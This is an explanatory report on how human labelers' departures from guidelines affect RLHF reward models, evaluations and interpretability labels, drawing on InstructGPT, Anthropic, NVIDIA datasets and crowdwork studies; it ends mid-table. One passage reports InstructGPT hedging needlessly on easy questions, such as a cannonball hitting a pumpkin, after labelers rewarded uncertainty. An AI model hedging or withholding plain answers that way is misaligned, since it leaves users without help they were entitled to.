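# How human labelers' departures from their instructions affect AI reward models, evaluations and interpretability labels

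## What are human labelers asked to do, and where do their labels go?

Companies that build large language models pay people, called labelers, annotators, raters or crowdworkers, to judge what the models write. Following the developer's written guidelines, a labeler compares two answers, grades one, writes a better one or describes what one part of a model does. The developer then treats the results as a record of what it wants from the model. The best-known use of these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human comparisons of answers to train one model to score answers, then uses those scores to train another.

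Labelers do not always follow the guidelines. Some misread a rule, some skip a step to save time, and some substitute their own judgment for the developer's. The resulting labels look like any others in the dataset. How much harm they do depends on what the developer uses them for.

### Writing the rules and choosing the labelers

Developers publish little about human labeling. Lambert's short textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the collection of human comparisons as among the most opaque parts of the process. Its example of labeling instructions is the set OpenAI released for InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT.

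To build InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. The researchers wrote the guidelines, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and amended confusing or inconsistent instructions. They chose labelers partly for agreement with their own judgments. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for writing. The researchers also asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge, and made the final choice subjectively.

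The guidelines defined a good answer as helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, labelers were in most cases to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They were to prefer the more helpful one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. Applying this rule takes several judgments of degree, and two careful labelers could easily disagree.

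This rule applied only to the final evaluations. During training data collection, the researchers had told labelers to put helpfulness first. The same pair of answers could therefore deserve opposite labels at different stages of the project, and a labeler who kept following the earlier priority during the final evaluations would have broken the new instructions.

### The same job in 2026

Leaked documents give a partial view of how OpenAI runs this work now. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts to describe a project in which hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes below a summary of that person's past use of the chatbot. The contractor then summarizes what the user seems to be asking for, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT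 responses. InstructGPT's labelers also had to infer the user's intent. Having Project Lily's contractors write it down at least lets someone else check whether they understood the request before judging the responses.

The guide defines an excellent response as one that grasps the user's intent, helps accurately and reads as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A narrower rule allows ChatGPT to write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a second-hand account of the same reporting. Contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise assess accuracy, so a high rating from Project Lily is poor evidence that an answer is true. One reviewer complained that the rules change constantly and often conflict.

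*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google also use human review, as OpenAI does. Anthropic confirmed that it does so for users who opt in, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats.

A reviewer often checks labelers' work before it becomes training data. Some OpenAI contractors only check other contractors' work, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people, according to documents described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). They write feedback and look for labelers who had an AI do the job, which employers have dismissed several labelers for doing. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI, including Grammarly, or AI-detection software. They are instructed to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Because reviewers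 also make judgments under written rules, they can break those rules too.

About 200 labelers in the United States graded answers for *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, using guidelines that defined every rating level and included worked examples. Scale AI then put each annotation through automated checks and at least two human reviews, and 37,120 samples remained after filtering.

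### From a ranking to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of what their labelers saw for an example request to summarize a news article. The labeler scores each summary from 1 to 7 and ticks yes or no for a list of faults, such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. On a later page, the labeler ranks the summaries against each other, with ties allowed. In the example, summary A, about parrots imitating human speech, ranks first, above summary B, about parrots telling two noises apart. The record that A ranked above B for this request is a preference label.

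As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the others on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Many projects ask labelers how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points, but then use only which answer they preferred for training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers without ties contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each such ranking produced 6 to 36 preference labels. This saves money, but a labeler who misunderstands a single prompt can add as many as 36 bad labels to the data.

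The labels go to the reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. Training ties that number to human choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their games:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 73%. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the label favors A and 1.31 if it favors B, in which case training raises B's score relative to A's. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, because the penalty depends only on the difference between scores.

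The penalty depends on the prompt, the winning summary and the losing one. It has no term for whether the labeler read both summaries to the end or which guideline they had in mind. Unless someone catches a bad label before training, the reward model will fit it along with the rest.

In the last step, the reward model is used to train the policy, the language model that users will eventually meet. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, in the case of InstructGPT) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty lowers the reward as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started as, which limits how much the policy can change to raise its score. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the answers in place of the labelers, who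 had seen none of them.

Direct preference optimization, one of the newer methods, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). It still uses the same kind of labels.

### What else labelers produce

InstructGPT's training began with demonstrations, which are example answers written by labelers. The training set held about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, and the language model learned to imitate them before any reward model existed. The language model was therefore trained directly on any mistakes labelers made in their demonstrations.

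Labelers also graded InstructGPT after it was trained. The main measure of success was how often they preferred its answers, and they chose the largest version over the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. If a model's graders share a habit with the people who trained it, they will mistake that habit for quality. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this with a separate group who had produced no training data, and that group favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. A quirk of the original team is therefore an unlikely explanation, though both groups could share a habit.

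A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points attached, that an expert writes for a task so that a person or another model can grade answers to it. A faulty criterion affects every answer graded with that rubric. For one common kind of interpretability label, a labeler reads the passages that most strongly activate some part of a neural network and writes down what they have in common. For another kind, labelers mark concepts in the training data, such as the wing color of a bird in a photograph, and the developer trains a model to base its answers on those concepts.

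### Broken rules and wrong labels

A protocol violation is a label that someone produced by breaking a rule in the guidelines, whether or not the label is correct. For example, InstructGPT's labelers were generally supposed to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. Some instead used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak, which broke the rule but may still have produced correct rankings.

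Labelers can also cause problems by following their instructions, and this can do more damage because no one is doing anything wrong. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning that answers should acknowledge uncertainty. The model then hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed factors and possibilities. The researchers suspect that labelers who followed the humility rule favored hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not test the explanation by changing the rule and retraining. If they are right, labelers who followed the rule more strictly would have made the hedging worse.

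When rules conflict, as the contractor on Project Lily described, a labeler may have to break one no matter which answer they choose. A labeler who follows every rule can still miss a false date. These problems need different fixes. Skipped steps call for supervision, bad rules need rewriting, and missed factual errors may call for a labeler who knows the subject.

A preference label does not record how the labeler reached it, so it is hard to tell afterward whether the labeler followed the instructions. Some projects also ask for written reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort these reasons by the factors they mentioned. Factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as correctness and helpfulness, appeared in 90.1% of them, matters of style in 5.9%, and agreement with the user's views and similar factors in 1.4%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* takes this as a sign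 that the guidance worked. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a labeler who chose an answer for its style could still write down the reasons the guidelines call for.

### The usual checks

Agreement is how often labelers give the same label to the same item, including when they share a misreading. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening labelers for agreement with the researchers did not produce a group whose members agreed more with each other.

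Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two labelers would reach by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). With two equally common options, chance agreement is 50%, so 72.6% observed agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45. Kappa can be far higher on narrower tasks. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), which reviews quality control in several language datasets, lists a dataset on which linguistics specialists reached 0.933.

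A gold item is a task with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary tasks to test the labeler. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends gold items for objective work with strictly defined rules, where managers can prepare an answer key in advance. The key sometimes comes from labelers themselves. In one dataset of tweets in the 2023 review, the gold items were the tweets on which earlier labelers had agreed perfectly. Gold items reveal only wrong answers, so the labeler with the translation service would pass.

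Adjudication settles conflicting labels by discussion, by an expert's decision or by a further review. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) suggests either having experts curate the labels or taking a majority vote and letting experts break ties. The value of an expert's ruling depends on whose judgment the label should express, which Coyne argues developers rarely make explicit. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) filters labels instead of adjudicating them. Three to five people label each item independently, and the dataset keeps the three labels that agree most. This removes careless outliers, but sometimes it also removes the label of the only person who read the guidelines properly. Most InstructGPT comparisons had no conflicting labels to adjudicate or filter, because only one person labeled each comparison to save money.

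## How often do labelers depart from their instructions, and why?

There is no reliable overall rate at which labelers depart from their instructions. The best measurement of any one kind of departure comes from a 2023 experiment in which researchers told crowdworkers not to use a language model. Their main estimate was that 24% used one anyway. Other studies have found labelers misreading a rule or answering without reading the question, but mostly in small samples. The evidence for deliberate sabotage is one anonymous contractor's account.

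Many figures that look like violation rates measure agreement or accuracy instead.

### Using a forbidden AI tool

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asked 720 people on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for paid studies, to summarize the abstract of a medical paper. They randomly assigned the workers to nine groups of about 80. They told some groups nothing about AI, asked others to use their own words, and directly asked others not to use a language model. They also made it harder for some workers to use one, either by showing the abstract as an image or by disabling copy and paste.

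They then estimated AI use in three ways. They trained a classifier to tell older, human-written summaries from ones generated by OpenAI's models. They looked for traces, such as an implausibly fast finish or stray text pasted in from the ChatGPT website. And they asked the workers afterward. These are the results for the three groups that faced no obstacle:

| What workers read about AI | Classifier estimate | Left traces | Admitted it |
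| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 27.6% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| A request to use their own words | 28.5% | 4.4% | 13.2% |
| A request not to use a language model | 24.0% | 7.1% | 3.0% |

The last row is the clearest measure of rule-breaking. The middle row arguably counts too, since a chatbot's words are not the worker's own. By the classifier's estimate, the request in that row made no difference.

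The three methods produce very different estimates for the group under the ban. Traces catch only careless users, so 7.1% is probably too low. Admissions miss even more, since only 11 of the 31 workers in the whole experiment whose traces showed AI use admitted it. The classifier, by contrast, may overcount. In an earlier run with 168 workers, it attributed 9% of the summaries to AI even when the worker had copied no text. Some of those workers may have retyped a chatbot's answer, but other cases could be false alarms. The classifier's 24% estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of roughly 19% to 30%, because the group had only about 80 people. The true rate was probably between 7% and 24%, and nearer 24% if the classifier was as accurate as its makers believed.

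The ban on AI use cut the share of people who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, but it changed the classifier's estimate of AI use by less than four points. The ban may have changed what people were willing to say more than what they did. Part of the drop in admissions may be due to chance, though, because 6.6% and 9.1% admitted AI use in the two groups that faced both the ban and an obstacle. Across all nine groups, the ban did reduce AI use significantly, and the classifier's estimate fell to about 16% when an obstacle was added to the ban.

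Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40.1% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others. They were also much more similar to one another, but a reviewer who checked them one at a time for quality would have had no reason to reject them.

Older and newer figures on AI use are weaker evidence of rule-breaking. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of 46 summaries by 44 workers involved a language model. The workers were on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and their instructions asked for careful reading and at least 100 words. The instructions did not mention AI, so using it broke no stated rule. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions. Velutharambath,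 Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite that figure without separating permitted from forbidden use.

Velutharambath and colleagues also ran their own survey, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. We cannot infer from this how many workers used AI, because a researcher who noticed one such answer among thousands counts the same as one who noticed hundreds. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, who have run more studies and may also be better at spotting AI text. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it, which the instructions did not forbid.

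All of these figures come from writing tasks. A preference label takes one click, so a chatbot saves a labeler less typing, though it can still save the effort of reading two long answers. Demonstrations, rubrics and written justifications are closer to the summarization task, so the 2023 estimates probably apply better to them. ChatGPT was less than eight months old when Veselovsky and colleagues ran the experiment with the ban, and they expected their estimates to go out of date quickly.

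### What contractors for AI companies report

Some people who label data for AI developers say that they or their colleagues depart from their instructions, but there is no measured rate. Three contractors on OpenAI projects spoke to Cox for his September 2026 report in 404 Media. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that employers had caught "tons" of them in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% of the group or 20%. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that had employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it removes people immediately once it confirms a case, but didn't say how many it had removed.

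The documents Cox obtained also show which signs reviewers look for to catch labelers who use AI, including repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very quick work. Reviewers may not tell a labeler what made them suspicious, because labelers who know the signs can hide them. Contractors also post examples in Slack and ask each other whether the examples are AI-generated. One contractor said the answer is "usually" yes. But people presumably post only the examples that already look suspicious. The reporting cannot show how many labelers use AI without getting caught.

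A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, said they either paid no attention and chose answers at random, or deliberately chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

Sabotage does more damage per label than random clicking. In 100 comparisons where one answer is clearly better, a labeler who clicks randomly gets about 50 wrong, while a competent saboteur gets nearly all of them wrong. Nobody has checked this contractor's account against their labels, and we can't tell from one person's story how common either habit is.

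### Answering without reading

One rough indication of how often labelers skip reading their instructions comes from a survey of professional labelers. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) collected 363 responses from employees of five labeling companies. The survey included two checks for careless reading. One asked the same thing twice, once positively and once negatively, and the other was an open question whose text told readers to reply with particular words. The researchers discarded 65 respondents, or 18%, for failing these checks. The respondents may have taken less care over a survey than over their paid work, and some may have struggled with the language.

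The other indication comes from a linguistics study, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026). It asked people to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment was plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or a reference to one specific person. Hartmann reports that he had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers (56.1%) and describes inattentiveness as a problem with the group.

Hartmann removed everyone who scored below chance on a few items that required opening the original Reddit thread, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. The second step discards half the group however carefully people work, so it would be wrong to conclude that 56% of crowdworkers ignored their instructions. The procedure also eliminated five of the seven students he had recruited locally for their strong results in linguistics classes.

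The share who failed the attention check itself was much smaller. Hartmann started with 48 people (the 41 crowdworkers and seven students) and ended with 20. If 20 was half of those who passed the check, about 40 passed and about eight failed, or 17%. That is close to the 18% in the survey of professionals, but the match may be a coincidence because the check was weak. Each person saw only four such items with three options each, so scoring below chance meant getting none or one right. Someone who guessed every time would fail with a probability of only (2/3)⁴ + 4 × (1/3) × (2/3)³, or about 59%. An attentive person could also fail if they found the items hard.

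### Misreading a rule, or replacing it

Labelers sometimes depart from their instructions because they misread them. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) asked students to label sentences from German restaurant reviews with the opinion expressed about food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general. Students were supposed to leave a category blank if the sentence did not mention it. Two of them marked every unmentioned category as neutral instead, even though both had received written guidelines and a training video. As a result, when a sentence mentioned only food and service, they also recorded neutral opinions of the ambience and the prices.

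The project had about 30 places for student labelers: three for each batch of 200 sentences, with five batches for each of two versions of the task. If a different student filled each place, the two who misread the rule were about 7% of the group. The sample is tiny, but it shows that misreading a rule can cause consistent errors, in this case on every sentence with an unmentioned category and always in the same direction. The final label was decided by majority vote among the three students, so the vote would have removed the mistake if the two who misread the rule worked on different batches and adopted it if they shared one.

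Labelers also replace a rule they have read with one they find more sensible. Hartmann's instructions listed "everyone", "no one" and "nobody" as plural, but many participants labeled them generic. Their comments suggest that they relied either on the singular verb or on another part of the instructions, which described statements about all members of a group as generic. Hartmann decided that his scheme was inconsistent and revised it.

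This affected three items. Counting "generic" as correct on all three raised the average accuracy of the 20 selected participants from 78.5% to 79.7%. Overriding this rule therefore explains only about one of the 21.5 percentage points of error.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a large public dataset of preference labels. The crowdworkers were allowed to use their own standard, and they agreed with Anthropic researchers on about 63% of comparisons, a much-quoted figure. If both options are equally common, that is a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.26. The researchers call this agreement poor compared with similar projects.

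The remaining 37% is not a violation rate, because the researchers largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a variety of views would be worth more than a smaller, carefully checked dataset. They also looked at the roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, rather than selecting for agreement.

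The researchers did give workers one firm rule, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. Workers still often preferred answers containing broken web links, though they could have found the problem by clicking on them. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, so the workers skipped no required step, but these labels still broke the honesty rule. Nobody counted how many such labels there were.

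### Do labelers' own explanations show that they follow the rules?

The most encouraging evidence comes from the written explanations in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Of these, 90.1% mentioned factors close to the dataset's criteria, and only 5.9% mentioned style, such as friendliness or humor. If labelers were routinely following their own taste instead of NVIDIA's criteria, we might expect more of them to mention it.

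One reason to discount this is that the researchers had already filtered the explanations. The word-level analysis used 6,618 of them, one per comparison, each from a labeler whose preference matched the final label. The language-model analysis appears to cover the same set. This filter excludes labelers who disagreed with their colleagues, and those labelers are the most likely to have misread the guidelines.

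The 90.1% is also a loose measure. A language model answered yes or no to questions such as whether an explanation discussed how relevant, informative or well written the answers were. Almost any sensible comparison of two answers would mention one of these. The much more specific guidelines ranked following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and told labelers to search the internet when unsure of a fact. An explanation that calls an answer "more accurate" does not show that the labeler looked anything up.

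A labeler who mentions style hasn't necessarily broken a rule. The guidelines allowed a slight preference based on personal taste when two answers were otherwise equally good, and their sample explanation for such a case gives "style and formatting" as the reason.

Labelers may not know their own reasons, either. Psychologists have found people giving reasons for choices they never made, an effect known as choice blindness. In the NVIDIA data, labelers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, but the researchers also suggest that labelers may have favored whichever answer they read last. If they did, few would have known it or recorded it as a reason.

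On balance, the explanations make it unlikely that many of these labelers openly preferred charm or flattery to substance. But the explanations are poor evidence of whether the labelers followed the more demanding rules.

### Unclear instructions as a cause

Rädsch and colleagues asked professional labelers what caused problems in their work. The 298 who passed the attention checks cited poor instructions most often, followed by concentration problems (50%) and poor input data (45%). Labelers have a reason to blame the instructions rather than themselves, but the researchers also ran an experiment.

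The task was to outline medical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. The researchers chose 234 frames, about half of them to represent particular conditions such as motion blur, poor lighting or overlapping instruments. They already had high-quality reference outlines for these frames. They then wrote three versions of the instructions:

- a short text of 168 words on seven slides, with the most common cases
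- a longer text of 446 words on ten slides, with counterexamples and uncommon cases
- the longer text with annotated pictures, 961 words on 16 slides, which also covered rare cases

Four professional labeling companies, and MTurk workers as a fifth group, each labeled all 234 frames four times under each of the three versions of the instructions, producing 14,040 labeled images. The labelers were 156 professionals and 708 MTurk workers. Each person saw only one version, and the researchers answered no questions about the instructions.

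They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the labeler's outline and the reference, divided by the sum of the two areas. Two outlines that each cover 100 pixels and share 90 score 0.9. The researchers called a score of zero a severe error. It means there was no overlap, usually because the labeler missed an instrument or marked the wrong thing.

With the longer text, severe errors rose by a median of 0.4% across the five providers compared with the short text, and the statistical analysis found no significant effect. In the survey, however, the labelers had said that comprehensive text improves their work.

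The version with pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by between 13.6% and 52.3% compared with the longer text. The odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those under the short text. Most of the gain came on difficult images. The pictures did not make outlines significantly more accurate once a labeler had found an instrument, so labelers seem to have learned from them what counted as an instrument rather than how to trace one.

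The type of labeler mattered even more. With the same instructions, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of an MTurk worker. With the short text, the professionals' median Dice score was 0.93, against 0.67 on MTurk. The MTurk workers were experienced, each with at least 5,000 accepted tasks and a 98% acceptance rate. But professionals labeled 72 images each and MTurk workers only four, so the professionals had more practice with this task. They also used different software and worked full-time in an office. It is unclear from the experiment which of these differences produced the gap.

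The version of the instructions with pictures was also the longest and the only one to cover rare cases, so the improvement can't be attributed to the pictures alone. Every provider also received that version last, so the improvement might partly reflect something the companies learned along the way, even though the individual labelers were new each time. The study used only one dataset. One labeling company, understand.ai, supplied the labels and paid for part of the work, and Rädsch had been its employee.

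Even so, errors fell substantially without any reported change in pay or supervision. The most likely explanation is that many of these labelers were willing to follow the rules but had not understood them. It is unclear how far this applies to judging chatbot answers, because a picture can show where an instrument's edge is but not what makes an answer "slightly less truthful".

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) presents a three-stage method meant to repair guidelines before labeling starts. First, workers search the internet for examples that the instructions don't settle, and give each one a short tag. The client then decides how labelers should treat some of these examples. Finally, other workers label the data with those decisions added to the instructions.

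One worker submitted a picture of a chihuahua, tagged "toy dog", for the question "Is there a dog in this image?" The researchers had thought only of children's toys and did not know that the phrase also means a small breed. Another worker submitted a photograph of the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter, which the researchers took for spam until they realized who he was.

The researchers tested the method with invented clients who had unusual needs. One wanted wolves and foxes counted as dogs, because the images would train a system to avoid animals. When workers saw a random set of examples, they were right 98.6% of the time on clear images and 41.7% of the time on ambiguous ones. Nine people labeled each image, and on the ambiguous ones the majority was wrong. Overall accuracy in this task was 66.4% when workers saw random examples and 91.0% when they saw the tags of ambiguous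 examples that the client had ruled on. Workers also applied these rulings to cases they had not seen. For example, after learning that a robot dog did not count, they correctly rejected stuffed toys.

The workers who mislabeled the wolves didn't break any rule, because nobody had told them about the client's plans. A developer who saw only the labels could easily have thought the workers were careless.

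Written tags of only a few words worked better than pictures in several of these tasks, while 278 extra words of text did not help in the surgical experiment. Each tag settled a case that workers would otherwise have guessed wrong. Settling such cases may matter more than whether the guidance comes as words or pictures, although the two tasks are too different to be sure.

The form of the question can also make a rule harder to apply. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they chose the better answer overall. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively. To make a single overall choice, each labeler has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. Some of the disagreement in such data probably comes from labelers weighing the two differently, which they don't have to do when the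 questions are separate.

### Time, pay and boredom

Labelers may lack the training to follow their instructions, or they may understand the rules perfectly but lack the time. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers and conducted 15 longer interviews. In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Some employers assign an estimated time to each task, and more than half of the workers who had such estimates said they were often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained of unclear evaluation metrics, which can leave them guessing which rules matter.

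The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay for time when no tasks were available. Workers paid by the task therefore have a reason to work fast. The MTurk workers in the June 2023 study earned $1 for a summary that the researchers expected to take about four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who used a chatbot to finish it in one minute would have earned $60 an hour.

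The survey shows that many labelers believe they cannot do the job properly in the time allowed, which could help explain why some skip steps. It did not examine anyone's labels, so it cannot show that rushed workers break more rules. The union that took part campaigns for better conditions, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond.

Some labelers also have more personal motives. The contractor who lost their job for using AI told Cox that they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Habit also seems to play a part. Veselovsky and colleagues found that people in the Prolific experiment who often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7% more likely to use it for the task. Knowing that researchers study AI use on such platforms made no significant difference to whether people used it.

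### Can a labeler's mood bias the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing work could gradually change what a labeler rewards, perhaps without the labeler noticing. A strained labeler might, for example, come to prefer answers that offer quick and strong emotional reassurance. The label would then reflect the labeler's condition as well as the quality of the answer.

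In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores depend on the labeler's state s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

The labeler's state, s, is not an input to the reward model, so the model learns an average over the states the labelers were in. Suppose rested labelers choose the warmer of two answers 50% of the time, strained labelers choose it 70% of the time, and strained labelers produce 30% of the labels. The average is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate of 56% more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50%. The effects of mood would mostly cancel out if moods varied independently in both directions around a stable judgment. But labelers on the same project may share deadlines and upsetting material, which could shift their judgments in the same direction.

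Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but have not yet measured any such shift. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain is about people who moderate harmful content, and much less is about people who compare chatbot answers. Strain could still affect the comparisons if workers move between the two jobs, or if the comparisons themselves contain disturbing material.

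The idea seems plausible and is not hard to test. A developer could check whether the same labeler prefers different kinds of answers early and late in a shift, or after a run of distressing tasks. The developer would need to know who made each label, when, and what they had seen before it. Preference datasets often include times, but they do not reliably identify the labeler and usually omit the labeler's earlier tasks.

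### Why there is no rate for any AI laboratory

The developers and their suppliers hold much of the missing information, including reviewers' decisions, completion times and dismissals. Neither Cox's documents nor Mercor's statement gives a rate of departures from instructions. The contractors who spoke to Cox did so anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press. The Communications Workers of America also says that nondisclosure agreements make it harder for workers to speak out. A labeling company also has little commercial reason to publish how many of its workers it has caught cheating.

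Even an open laboratory would have trouble measuring how often labelers depart from their instructions. Its records would show the violations that reviewers caught, so the recorded rate would rise when reviewers became stricter and fall when labelers became better at hiding violations. The rate would also depend on what the laboratory counted. Using a chatbot is a clear breach that can get a labeler fired, but a reviewer may never notice that a labeler preferred an answer with a dead link. One reviewer on Project Lily complained that the rules changed often and conflicted. In that situation, the laboratory would first have to decide which version of the rules each label should have followed.

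## When does a disputed label count as an error, and what does adjudication settle?

Two labelers can disagree without either breaking a rule. The guidelines may not cover the case, the user's request may have two sensible readings, or the labelers may value different things. But one of them may also have misread the task or clicked the wrong button.

One prompt in MultiPref, a public dataset of preference labels, asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea and the other offers some methods. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair as an example of a dispute about safety. A labeler who preferred the answer with methods may have overlooked a safety rule, or may have had no such rule to follow. Before calling that label an error, the developer has to decide what it wanted the labeler to report.

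### Three views of what a label is for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers. On the extension view, they stand in for a developer who has no time to judge every answer. A label is then wrong if the developer would have chosen differently, and the developer can overrule it without further argument. Someone would settle the dispute about the pet by consulting the company's policy. Coyne places InstructGPT under this view because its researchers chose labelers partly for agreeing with them.

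On the evidence view, labelers know something the developer doesn't. This may be a fact, such as whether the listed methods injure animals. A label that gets the fact wrong is then an error, whatever the developer thinks, and a vet's label should count for more than a layperson's. Labelers may also provide evidence of what the public thinks. In that case, a labeler who honestly reports an unpopular opinion hasn't made an error, but the results will mislead if the labelers as a group don't resemble the public.

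On the authority view, labelers make the decision themselves, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. An expert's disagreement does not make the labelers' verdict wrong, as long as the verdict is a reasonable reading of the question. The process can still go wrong, for example if the group is unrepresentative or a member has a chatbot vote for them.

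The choice of view determines which quality checks make sense. Gold items written by the developer suit the extension view. High agreement is a good sign when labelers are applying the developer's standard or reporting a fact. Coyne advises against checking labels by gold items or agreement when labelers represent public opinion or hold authority, because these checks penalize the differences that the developer wanted to record.

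Developers often mix these roles without saying so. Coyne classes Anthropic's HH-RLHF as an evidence project, since crowdworkers could decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. But Anthropic also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, so the workers' judgments were partly shaped by the researchers' own. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeler could take "harmless" to mean harmless by OpenAI's standards, the community's or the labeler's own. He suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why labelers so often disagree, though he doesn't test this.

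He proposes dividing the judgment into parts and choosing a role for each. A developer could ask specialists whether an answer is accurate, ask a representative sample whether it is offensive, and decide matters of house style itself.

### What labelers disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied disputes in two datasets of real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score. They counted a pair as disputed if labelers favored different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Labelers disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one labeler who strongly preferred it.

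The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 disputes in each dataset. The shares below total more than 100% because a dispute can have several causes.

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
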